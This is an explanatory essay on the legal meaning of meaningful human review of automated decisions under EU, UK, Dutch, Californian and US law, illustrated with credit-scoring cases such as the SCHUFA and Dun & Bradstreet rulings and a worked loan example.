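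The ruling matters mostly because the appeal court left the burden of proof with Uber, which had the records. Uber could name a team and describe a procedure, and the staff formally had the power to leave the accounts open. But the drivers had no way of finding out what happened inside that team, so the right would have been nearly impossible to enforce if the court had accepted the company's description.

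In the related cases, the court also applied Article 22 to systems whose individual decisions no one claimed to review, such as Uber's matching of drivers with passengers and Ola's scores for the likelihood of fraud. It ordered the companies to explain how these systems worked and rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold everything. The software that distributes rides largely determines a driver's income, even though any single ride matters little.

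Credit scoring raises a further problem because the company that computes a score may not be the one that refuses the loan. In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender's answer depends mainly on it.

### Quasi-automation

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems in which a person only rubber-stamps the software's decisions. He examines police who search airline passengers based on an algorithm's analysis of booking records and social media. Officers can in theory ignore a recommendation, but Wagner thinks they very rarely do, partly because the police use each search to test whether the algorithm is targeting the right people, and letting a flagged passenger go deprives the system of a result. Border guards also have only about 12 seconds on average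 to decide whether a traveller is legitimate.

Wagner's other main example is content moderation at Facebook. Algorithms and user complaints select the posts, low-paid contractors review each one in a few seconds, and another algorithm checks the contractors for consistency. He suggests that the company employs them partly to give the impression that people are deciding.

He proposes seven signs of quasi-automation:

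- The reviewer has little time for the task.
- The reviewer has few qualifications for it.
- The reviewer carries heavy legal liability if the system fails.
- The reviewer gets little support with demanding or distressing work.
- The reviewer has to adapt to the system, instead of the system serving the reviewer.
- The reviewer lacks some of the relevant information.
- The reviewer has no authority to change the decision, or hardly ever uses it.

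Wagner treats liability as a warning sign because an organisation may keep a person in the process to take the blame, as in Elish's moral crumple zone. But liability usually makes people more careful, and surgeons carry heavy liability while having a great deal of control. Liability is therefore suspicious mainly alongside other signs, such as having only a few seconds per case.

The rate at which a reviewer disagrees with the software is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the software's decisions were wrong. Suppose software refuses 1,000 loan applications and 20 of the refusals are wrong. A reviewer who reverses exactly those 20 disagrees with the software in 2 percent of cases, but so does a reviewer who reverses 20 refusals at random and most likely corrects none of the mistakes. A reviewer who never disagrees, however, is probably useless, because software that makes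 no mistakes is rare.

Wagner objects that the rules assume either a person or a machine is responsible. Once a person is formally in the loop, the protections against automated decisions no longer apply and the person becomes liable, even though the software still decides. He would extend the rules for full automation to quasi-automated systems. WP251 largely does this already for data protection, but it doesn't help the police officer or the driver of a partly automated car. Wagner points to aviation, where EU law calls for a "just culture" that does not punish staff for honest mistakes in line with their training, so investigators can focus on fixing the system.

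### Britain's new test

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not cover earlier decisions. The ICO describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*.

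The new articles are in the UK GDPR chapter called *Rights of the data subject*. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Applying this test must include considering how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or likely behaviour. Article 22B keeps tight restrictions on decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. For other significant decisions, an organisation can generally use full automation if it provides the safeguards in Article 22C. It must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest the outcome, and give them access to human intervention.

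Under Article 22D, a minister can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, declaring whether there is meaningful human involvement in particular kinds of case. These regulations could give companies certainty, or stop a sector from passing off a weak form of review as meaningful. But a minister could also declare a weak form of review sufficient.

The ICO's draft guidance of 31 March 2026 fills in the details. To be meaningfully involved, a person should:

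- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

A person has to be meaningfully involved in every decision. Checking a sample is not enough, because the unchecked decisions would have no human involvement. The organisation should also record what the person did. In one of the ICO's examples of meaningful involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and the human resources manager reviews the data before deciding whether to issue a warning. In an example the ICO treats as solely automated, a bank's software raises customers' credit limits and a person looks at a case only if the customer objects.

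People who only design the system or enter the data do not count as meaningfully involved. The ICO's reason is that design happens long before any decision about a particular person and cannot change that person's outcome. This is nearly the opposite of Wood's view that, for weapons, the people who set the rules have all the control that matters. Both views can be right, because people can control a system without being involved in its individual decisions. For example, the engineers who set a credit model's threshold control the model, but they do not consider any particular applicant's case.

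The ICO took comments on the draft guidance until 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026). The guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (ICO, 2026).

Companies in Britain now have less to gain by faking a review. Under the old Article 22, a bank without meaningful review needed one of the three exceptions and might have had to stop automating the decision. Now it can usually continue if it offers the safeguards. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* says employers can either admit that the process is automated and provide the safeguards, or redesign it so that someone is really involved. Admitting to automation is better for the applicant than faking a review, because it gives her the right to challenge the decision. But the new law also makes it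 easier to remove reviewers who were doing useful work.

### The Dutch and Californian versions

The Dutch data protection authority has examined the reviewer's work in more detail than most regulators. It consulted on its guidance in March 2025 and published the final version that July. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the guidance covers the people, the technology, the process and the governance around them. The consultation text offers questions to consider rather than a checklist, because what matters differs from case to case.

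Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens asks whether human reviewers can use information that the algorithm lacks and correct mistakes in its data. A misplaced decimal comma may make a payment look like fraud, and an address field may be blank because the person has a protected address. A reviewer may need to phone the person to find the cause, though the authority warns that such questions can burden the person. Reviewers should understand in general terms how the algorithm reaches its results. If no one person understands both the software and the field it is used in, such as medicine, the authority suggests having a team do the review.

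The design of the screen can also influence the decision. A risk score shown in red can lead a reviewer to suspect guilt before reading anything. Reviewers tend to hold on to whatever they see first, so the authority suggests sometimes having them decide before they see the algorithm's answer. It also suggests adding people the algorithm did not select to the list, so that reviewers cannot assume everyone on it deserves suspicion.

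The authority declines to set a minimum time per case because the right amount depends on the decision, but it warns against daily quotas and against giving reviewers powers they cannot use in practice. In one example, a manager sees at once that the system has linked an alert about underperformance to the wrong employee, but nobody has shown the manager how to correct the system. In a real case from Poland, employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into groups. Staff could change the result but rarely did. The system recorded every change, and a trainer had warned them that the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves.

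The guidance is not law, but the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens uses it in its supervision. In *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken*, the regulator refers to the guidance when asking the Dutch tax authority for a plan on automated risk selection.

California's privacy agency defined human involvement in rules that took effect in January 2026. The rules apply to significant decisions, such as those about loans, housing, jobs or healthcare, if technology replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means the business uses the technology's output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, must analyse it along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision. Businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions have until January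 2027 to comply.

The California rule resembles WP251 but also requires the person to review and analyse the output. This addition is useful because someone can have the competence and authority to change a decision without using them. The rule sets no minimum time for the review, so a business could argue that a quick look counts as analysis. An earlier draft would also have covered technology that substantially *helped* people decide. The agency narrowed the definition after businesses objected that it would include a great deal of ordinary software. This makes the rules easier to apply, but their coverage now depends more on whether the human involvement is real.

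### Oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also concerns human control, but it follows the approach of product safety law. It covers "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Unlike data protection law, which deals with a person's part in one decision, Article 14 is about whether people can supervise the system at all.

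Under paragraph 1, providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This includes giving the systems a suitable interface. The purpose of this oversight, under paragraph 2, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks that arise from foreseeable misuse or remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements.

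Under paragraph 3, the amount of oversight depends on the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. Providers can build in measures such as a confirmation screen, specify measures such as a second reviewer for the *deployer* (the organisation that uses the system), or do both. This flexibility lets the article cover very different systems, since a tool that sorts job applications overnight and one that controls machinery need different kinds of supervision. It also leaves providers a lot of room to decide what is proportionate.

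Paragraph 4 lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

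A system must make these things possible, but it can comply even if the person overseeing it fails to do them. Awareness of automation bias is the weakest item, since knowing about a bias may not be enough to avoid it. Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Paragraph 5 is the only part of Article 14 that requires people to confirm each result. It covers only systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as facial recognition. No one may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work if it would be disproportionate.

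A bank that complies with Article 14 can therefore still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR. For example, one employee might watch a dashboard while software processes 5,000 credit applications a day. She understands the model, notices when its refusals suddenly rise and can stop it. This may be good oversight, and it could catch a fault that no one reading single files would see. But she takes no part in deciding any application, so each refusal is still solely automated. Conversely, a bank could have a person decide every case carefully and still fail Article 14 because nobody can detect that the system is malfunctioning.

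These duties do not apply yet. The law of July 2026 postponed most obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. Article 14 of the AI Act does not apply directly to a car's emergency braking or automated driving, which remain under type-approval rules. The Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. This suits decisions made too fast for a person to press a stop button, but any such requirement will reach drivers later and in a different form.

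### Four conditions and a checklist

The rules above overlap a good deal, and a group of researchers has tried to identify what effective oversight needs in general. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, which Sterz and colleagues published in 2024, proposes four conditions. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, adopts them in this form:

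- The system gives the person the means to intervene and override it.
- The person has the information needed to understand and evaluate its decisions.
- The person has *agency*, meaning they are in a position to override the system when they should.
- The person has *fitting intentions*, meaning they are trying to reduce the risks and treat people fairly.

Means and agency are easy to confuse. The Polish job advisers had the means to change the algorithm's result, but fear of having to explain themselves reduced their agency. They needed managers who would support them. When Britain's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, its external advisory group lacked the means to intervene and needed formal power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

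Fitting intentions are a safeguard missing from WP251, the ICO's criteria and the Californian definition. The Dutch authority imagines an intermediary that decides insurance claims and tells both its programmers and its reviewers not to favour policyholders too often. A reviewer there could be well trained, well informed and free to change any result, and still use that freedom against the claimant. Because intentions are hard to inspect, a regulator could start with targets, bonuses and written instructions, which are easier to inspect.

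The EDPS followed its paper in May 2026 with the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, a self-assessment tool for EU institutions. Under the checklist, staff using any system whose output may affect people should train on known failures, and more than one person should independently check high-stakes decisions. Staff should also sometimes decide without the software, so the organisation can see whether they still can. Where operators supervise a system and can intervene, they should have a maximum workload per shift, have no other tasks while reviewing, and be able to halt the entire system without fear of reprisal if they suspect a wider fault.

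The EDPS warns that oversight is no "silver bullet" and that completing the checklist does not prove compliance with the law. It also says that a system that often needs people to step in to prevent harm is badly designed and should not be used until it is fixed. By that standard, an organisation that presents a high number of overrides as evidence of good supervision may also be showing that its software is not ready.

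| Rule | When the person acts | Required knowledge | Authority | Time | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 with WP251 | Before the decision is final | Competence to change the decision; all relevant data | To change the decision | Not specified | Degree of involvement recorded in the impact assessment |
| UK Article 22A with draft guidance | Before the decision applies, in every case | System's logic, outputs, limits and risks | Discretion to alter the decision | No minimum, but early enough to change the outcome | Record of how the person was involved |
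| Dutch guidance | At one or more points before the final decision | How the algorithm works in general; facts it may lack | To overrule without being punished for it | Enough for the decision at hand | Override rates, complaints and planted errors |
| California | In making the decision | How to interpret and use the output | To make or change the decision | Not specified | No specific test of the reviewer |
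| AI Act Article 14 | While the system is in use | Its abilities and limits; automation bias | To disregard, override or stop | Not specified | Technical documentation and system logs |
| EU checklist of May 2026 | During and after use | Training on failures and bias | To override, and to halt the system | Maximum workload per shift | Override logs, audits and planted anomalies |

None of these rules sets a minimum number of minutes per decision. A fixed minimum would be easy to enforce, but it would be too long for a missing signature and too short for a disputed fraud allegation. Workload limits seem a better approach, because an employer who assigns 400 files in a seven-hour day has in effect allowed an average of 63 seconds for each.

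### Before the decision or on request

The law uses human review for two purposes, as distinguished in *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths and LOTI, a technology organisation for London's local councils. A person's involvement helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and organisations may also have to provide human review as a separate duty. The right to human intervention under Article 22C is an example of the second purpose, and it applies because nobody was meaningfully involved in making the decision.

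A review requested after a refusal cannot make the refusal a human decision, because the ICO requires human involvement before the decision takes effect. By the time a person reverses a mortgage refusal, the applicant may already have lost the house. Later review also helps only those who ask for it, and people who don't know that software refused them, or who assume the bank is right, will not ask.

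Reviewing every decision in advance can take more staff time than reviewing only those that people challenge, while giving each case less attention. Suppose a bank's software recommends 10,000 refusals a year. Spending five minutes on each would take employees 833 hours. If they instead reviewed only the 3 percent that applicants challenged, at 30 minutes each, the work would take 150 hours. Those 300 applicants would get six times as much review time, from someone who had also heard their side, but the other 9,700 would get none. Five minutes may be enough to spot a wrong entry but not to reconsider a difficult case.

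California's rules allow something like this exchange. Consumers can normally opt out of automated technology for significant decisions, but in many cases a business does not have to offer an opt-out if it lets them appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the result. A bank could also combine the two approaches by having an employee read the doubtful applications first and offering a full review to anyone refused. Under the ICO's rule against spot checks, the bank would still have to treat refusals of unread applications as automated.

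Human review on request can also be a token step. A second employee who looks at the same score and reaches the same answer would add very little. British law defines "human intervention" in Article 22C less closely than it defines human involvement before the decision. The parallel rules for law enforcement in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) expressly refer to "meaningful human involvement" in reconsidering certain decisions, and require consideration of how far the new conclusion rests on profiling. Ministers could use their powers to set a similar standard for banks.

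### Staging a review

Critics object that organisations can satisfy these tests by appearing to review decisions. A company can write a policy that gives its staff authority, train them and log their clicks. It then has evidence for nearly every criterion, even if the staff approve whatever the software suggests. A log can show that an employee opened a file for three minutes, but not whether she thought about it. The problem also arises in practice, since the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

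If a regulator accepts token human review as meaningful, applicants lose their rights against automated decisions without getting a real review. Staff may also take the blame for choices made when the company bought or designed the software. The Dutch authority mentions a 2024 discussion in which Wagner and Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, raised this danger. The authority also compares human review of a fundamentally broken process to a sticking plaster.

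Regulators have responded mainly by asking for evidence of what reviewers do. The most direct method is what the Dutch authority calls mystery shopping, in which the organisation mixes deliberately wrong results with real ones and counts how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers approve 45 of 50 planted errors, their training certificates and job descriptions are not evidence that the review works. The EDPS checklist includes a similar test, on the condition that it does not affect real applicants or disrupt the operators' work.

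The EDPS also thinks that when staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system, rather than the staff, is deciding, and protect people accordingly. Its paper offers advice, not a legal interpretation, but this fits the approach of the Amsterdam court, which left it to Uber to show that its employees had done more than confirm the result.

Testing also has limits. The Dutch authority acknowledges that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm openly. A target for overrides would be worse, because a reviewer who has to disagree with 5 percent of results can meet the target by picking cases at random. Planted errors, such as an extra zero in an income, are also likely to be cruder than real ones. A model that slightly undervalues every self-employed applicant may look correct in each file. Finding that kind of error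 requires comparing groups of decisions, which a reviewer who sees one applicant at a time can't do.

Even so, an organisation cannot easily pass a planted-error test with paperwork alone. If it fails, it can either give its reviewers more time, information and freedom to disagree, or accept that its decisions are automated and give applicants the corresponding rights.

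## Lending: credit scores and the right to a human review

A bank's software can refuse a personal loan within seconds, but most applicants could wait a day or two, which leaves time for someone to read the file. Whether anyone does depends largely on two cutoff scores that the bank chooses. The software refuses applications below the lower score and approves those at or above the higher one. In the EU, court rulings since 2023 and a law that took effect in November 2026 give refused applicants ways to challenge the decision.

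### One application, step by step

Suppose a woman in Munich applies on her bank's website for a €6,000 loan to buy a used car. The bank takes her income, rent and debts from the form, checks its own records and asks a credit agency for a report. The agency's file wrongly lists an unpaid €180 phone bill that belongs to someone with a similar name. She changed jobs four months ago for a higher salary.

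A credit score turns facts about a loan applicant, such as her phone bill and how long she has held her job, into one number that estimates how likely she is to repay. To build it, statisticians look at thousands of past loans, see which borrowers fell behind, and work out how many points each fact should add or subtract. The method assumes that she will behave like earlier borrowers with similar records. In this example, the bank's model gives her 47 points out of 100 because of the phone bill and her short time in the job.

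The software then compares her score with the bank's cut-offs. A lender can set the lower one by weighing what it earns on a good loan against what it loses on a bad one. If it earns *m* when a borrower repays and loses *L* when a borrower defaults, a loan with default probability *p* is worth making when

(1 − *p*)*m* > *pL*, which means *p* < *m* ÷ (*m* + *L*).

With *m* at €400 and *L* at €3,600, the bank breaks even at a default probability of 10 percent. If its funding costs rise and *m* falls to €300, the limit drops to 7.7 percent. The bank would then reject some people it would have accepted a week earlier, although nothing about them has changed.

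This bank automatically refuses applications that score below 50 points and approves those that score 70 or more. An underwriter, an employee who assesses credit risk, reads the applications in between. The woman's application scored 47, so the bank refuses it without an underwriter reading it.

| Stage | Who can change the outcome | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Staff who choose the sources; the applicant, if she knows about a mistake | In advance |
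| Score | Designers who choose the past loans and the method | In advance |
| Cut-offs | Managers who set the two numbers | In advance |
| Automatic approval or refusal | Nobody | None |
| Referral of the middle band | The underwriter | In the moment |
| Notice of refusal | Nobody, though it can show the applicant what to contest | None by itself |
| Complaint or review | An employee with the power to reverse the refusal | Afterwards |

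### Moving the cut-offs

Suppose 1,000 people apply to this bank. Of these, 100 score below 40, 120 from 40 to 49, 180 from 50 to 59, 220 from 60 to 69, 200 from 70 to 79, and 180 at 80 or above. An underwriter needs 20 minutes for each file.

| Refuse below | Approve from | Refused unread | Read by an underwriter | Approved unread | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70 | 220 | 400 | 380 | 133 hours |
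| 40 | 80 | 100 | 720 | 180 | 240 hours |
| 60 | 60 | 400 | 0 | 600 | None |
| No automatic refusals | 60 | 0 | 400 | 600 | 133 hours |

The first and last policies take the same amount of staff time, but under the last one a person considers every refusal before it is sent. However, the software now approves the 220 people who scored between 60 and 69, whose files an underwriter used to read. They will probably default more often than people with higher scores, which hurts the borrowers as well as the bank.

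A bank that considers only its own profit has little reason to prefer the last policy. Wrongly refusing the woman in Munich costs it the €400 it would have earned, while a bad loan costs it €3,600. It will therefore tend to have its underwriters check approvals that could become bad loans. Most people it wrongly refuses go elsewhere, and the bank never finds out that they would have repaid.

The second policy sends the most files to a person, but only if the bank hires more underwriters. If the bank keeps to 133 hours, each of the 720 files gets 11 minutes.

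### When the score is the decision

Many lenders use outside credit scores as well as their own. In Germany, they often buy a score from SCHUFA, a private credit agency that stores data on about 68 million people.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on one of these scores in *OQ v Land Hessen*, known as the SCHUFA ruling. A lender had turned down a woman, identified only as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked the agency for the data it held about her and for the deletion of entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

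OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse in 2018. The authority rejected her complaint in 2020, and she took it to an administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court saw that there would be a gap in the law if only the bank's refusal counted as an automated decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank could not, because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

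The CJEU examined each condition of Article 22 of the GDPR. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. On the score's effect, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases" when the score is too low.

Producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The CJEU thought that treating scoring as mere preparation could let companies get round Article 22 by dividing the work between them. Such scoring is prohibited unless one of the article's exceptions applies. The judges left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception, though that court seriously doubted that it did.

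### What becomes of the bank's human step

Suppose the bank in Munich gets its scores from an agency and now sends the 220 lowest-scoring applications to an employee, who confirms 215 refusals. A low score still leads to refusal in 98 percent of cases. Before the ruling, the bank and the agency could argue that a person had decided. Now that argument would probably fail, because the agency had already made a decision when it produced the score, before the employee reviewed the application.

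If the employee often approves people with low scores after looking at their payslips, the bank no longer draws strongly on the score, and Article 22 may not apply to either company. The test is how much the score determines the bank's decisions in practice, which the bank can check by counting how many people with low scores it accepts. The CJEU set no percentage, and it isn't clear how a court would treat a bank that accepts one low scorer in five.

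The judgment applies less clearly when a bank calculates its own score. Part of its reasoning depends on there being three parties, since the gap arises only if one company knows the method and another sends the refusal. A bank with its own model does both. The outcome should often be the same, though, because a bank that uses a nominal reviewer still faces the older objection that a token gesture does not count as human involvement.

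Article 22 can entitle the applicant to human intervention from whoever made the automated decision, and after this ruling that may be the agency. An agency employee can correct the phone bill and recalculate the score but can't grant a loan, so the woman in Munich would still need someone at the bank to look at her application again.

### What an agency has to explain

An applicant may learn little even after winning in court, as an Austrian case shows. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, rated her as not creditworthy. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her, including a score, suggested her credit standing was very good.

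In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the company had not explained itself sufficiently. The company had said only that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The ruling became final, but the company provided nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, considered that the company had done enough. CK went back to court, and the CJEU ruled in February 2025.

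The CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data. Without one they could not effectively give their point of view or contest the result. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because most people could not use either. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result.

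For the woman in Munich, such an explanation might be that she would have scored 56 without the unpaid phone bill and 51 with a year in her job. She would see at once that the bill wasn't hers and that removing it would send her application to the underwriter. She would learn less from the formula, even though it contains more information.

The company had also relied on trade secrecy. Under the CJEU's ruling, a company can still use that defence, but it must show the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. A country may not have a general rule that excludes access to trade secrets, as Austria did.

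Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* (2026) reports that Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on four cases brought against the credit agency SCHUFA on 21 October 2026. A lower court in Dresden had ordered the agency to disclose, among other things, how it weighted its main criteria. The federal court overturned those orders because the Dresden court had not established that the scores had decided any contract. People who are merely curious about a score have no right to this fuller explanation.

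But the judges also helped people who were refused. If someone shows that SCHUFA sent their score to a company and that the company turned them down around the same time, courts presume that the score was decisive. *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner* (2026) adds that SCHUFA can rebut this presumption and that the four cases went back to Dresden.

*Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, an article on the German digital rights site netzpolitik.org, compares this to lightning and thunder, because the court assumes that a score caused a refusal that closely follows it. The article supports that assumption but objects that people can see how the score was calculated only after they have been harmed. The objection is fair for an error such as the phone bill, which the woman would rather have found before she chose a car. The general right to see one's stored data helps a little, since it doesn't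 depend on a refusal, but it might not reveal how much the bill affected her score.

### The right to a review since November 2026

The EU's new consumer credit law avoids much of the argument about whether a person or a machine made the decision. Article 18 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) applies whenever a lender's assessment of a borrower "involves the use of automated processing of personal data", even if the assessment is not solely automated. A bank therefore cannot escape the article's duties by having an employee confirm the refusal, and an applicant whose file was read by an underwriter can still invoke the article if software was used in the assessment.

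The consumer can ask the lender for human intervention, which the directive defines as three rights:

- to get a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision
- to give her own point of view
- to request a review of both the assessment and the decision on the loan.

If the lender refuses her credit, it must tell her so without delay and inform her of the automated processing, her right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision. Lenders must base their assessment on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances. They may not use social networks as an external source or rely only on credit history. The woman's new salary therefore belongs in the assessment, although the directive doesn't set its weight.

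The rules have applied since 20 November 2026. Member states had until November 2025 to adopt their own laws, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023), but several missed the deadline. Germany passed its law in May 2026, according to the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026). Austria's new consumer credit act contains the three rights in section 17(5), according to Fellner Wratzfeld & Partners' *The Consumer Credit Amendment Act* (2026). The Irish regulations, described in Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026), and the Greek law, described in Bernitsas' *Greece’s New Consumer Credit Framework Is Now In Force* (2026), also apply from 20 November. The Dutch draft decree, described in Mondaq's *Implementation Decree CCD II And Consultation On The Commission Rules*, also included human intervention.

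The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, including many small "buy now, pay later" purchases that the old rules left out. It does not cover mortgages, as Calea Europeană's *Noi norme europene pentru creditele de consum se aplică din 20 noiembrie* (2026) notes. This is odd, because being refused a mortgage usually matters far more than being refused credit for a small purchase. Mortgage applicants can still rely on Article 22, but the lender can again dispute whether the decision was solely automated.

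Article 18 also does not specify how much the reviewer must know, how quickly the lender must answer, or whether the lender must keep the offer open in the meantime. Germany has added some detail, described in Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung nach CCD II* (2026). If a lender refuses someone because of an agency's report, it must name the database and the categories of data. Lenders may no longer tie the pay of staff who assess borrowers to the number or share of applications they approve. The financial regulator consulted on rules about those employees' expertise but had not issued a final version by mid-November.

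A reviewer cannot approve a loan out of sympathy, because the lender may lend only if the borrower is likely to repay as agreed. For ordinary consumer loans, German law used to allow a loan unless there were substantial doubts about repayment. An applicant with little credit history, none of it bad, could pass the old test and fail the new one. Some lenders may respond by raising their cut-offs, so the same law that gives applicants a right to human review may also lead to more refusals.

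### Choosing what goes into the score

Germany used the same law to regulate the score directly. Section 37a of its data protection act, in force since 20 November 2026, responds to the SCHUFA judgment and the doubts about the older provision. According to Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditscoring ab 20. November 2026* (2026), scores may not use a person's age, sex, name or address data, payments into and out of bank accounts, or data from social networks. Any other data must be shown to be relevant by a recognised statistical method.

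When legislators ban the use of certain data in credit scores, they exercise control in advance and protect people who never ask for a review. But a ban can also exclude information that would have helped someone. For example, a person with a short credit history but a steady salary might benefit if her score included her bank payments.

Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry's association, criticised the draft for banning address data without exception and argued that it did not provide the promised legal certainty. The act still does not clearly settle whether address data includes how long someone has lived at their current address, which SCHUFA takes into account.

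SCHUFA introduced a simpler score in March 2026. Mondaq's *The 2026 SCHUFA Score Reforms And Implications For Financial Services Firms* (2026) describes it as a points system that consumers can recalculate themselves, with 12 criteria instead of about 250. SCHUFA still uses older scores for particular industries and plans to end them by 2028, according to UA.News' *Schufa to update old credit scores under new rules* (2026), which cites Der Spiegel. People can find wrong entries more easily when they can recalculate their score, and a reviewer at the bank can go through it with them. The simpler score might predict repayment less well, though a lender can make up for some of that by looking at income and expenses.

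Under the EU's AI Act, AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit scores are high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. From December 2027, lenders will have to arrange human oversight of these systems and, before using one, assess its effect on fundamental rights. A points table that a credit manager wrote by hand would probably not count as AI, although the consumer credit rules would still cover its automated use.

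### Reasons without a reviewer in the United States

American law focuses on explaining the decision rather than on having a person review it. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, which is called an *adverse action*, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough, but "delinquent credit obligations" or "length of employment" would be a proper reason.

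If a refusal is based on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the agency and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy and dispute mistakes. The notice must state that the agency did not make the decision, which is close to the argument SCHUFA lost in Luxembourg. This does less harm in the American system, because the lender has to give reasons whether it calculated the score or bought it.

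In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for these rules, took the position that a lender may not use a model so complicated that the lender cannot give accurate reasons for a refusal. In a second circular in 2023, the bureau warned lenders not to tick the nearest item on a sample form if it was not the real reason. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in 2025, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, not the circulars.

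Federal law gives borrowers no general right to have a person reconsider their application. A borrower can complain to the lender, and many lenders will look again, but they don't have to.

The American notice would probably serve the woman in Munich better in the case of the phone bill. She would see a reason that mentions an unpaid debt and learn that something was wrong, even if she had never thought to ask for a review. The agency would then have to investigate, usually within 30 days, and she could apply again. From the European notice, she would learn that she may ask for an explanation, but many people will not bother to ask.

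The European rules are better for the applicant with the new job. "Length of employment" would be an accurate reason for refusing her, but it wouldn't help her, because she can't change the fact that she has been there only four months. She needs someone who can read the contract, see that her pay has risen and reverse the refusal. A reviewer is more useful if she knows what to tell them, so the best arrangement is probably to send specific reasons with every refusal and offer a reviewer to anyone who disputes them. The directive does not prevent European lenders from doing this.

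A lender can give an applicant a true reason for its decision and still leave her with a poor idea of what would change the result. When a model combines many related facts, there may be several honest ways to pick the main reasons. Someone with high debts, a low income and many recent loan applications might be told about any of the three.

### What lenders and borrowers gain from speed

Lenders have good arguments for deciding automatically. Software costs very little per application, which matters most for small loans. If a half-hour review costs €20 in wages, that is about 0.3% of the €6,000 car loan, but a third of the price of €60 shoes bought in instalments. HeadTopics' *Neue EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie verschärft Kontrollen für Buy-now-pay-later und Kleinstkredite* (2026) reports that German retailers expect extra work from manual reviews and warn that some popular ways to pay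 may disappear. That could happen, though the cost depends on how many people ask for a review.

Speed also matters to the borrower. Someone waiting for a car loan may lose the car to another buyer, and a family with a broken boiler may prefer a quick refusal to a slow one because it leaves them time to try elsewhere. Andreas Fuster and colleagues found in 2019 that online mortgage lenders in the United States processed applications about 20 percent faster than other lenders, with no increase in defaults. Those lenders still took weeks, so the result is better evidence for automating paperwork than for refusing people instantly.

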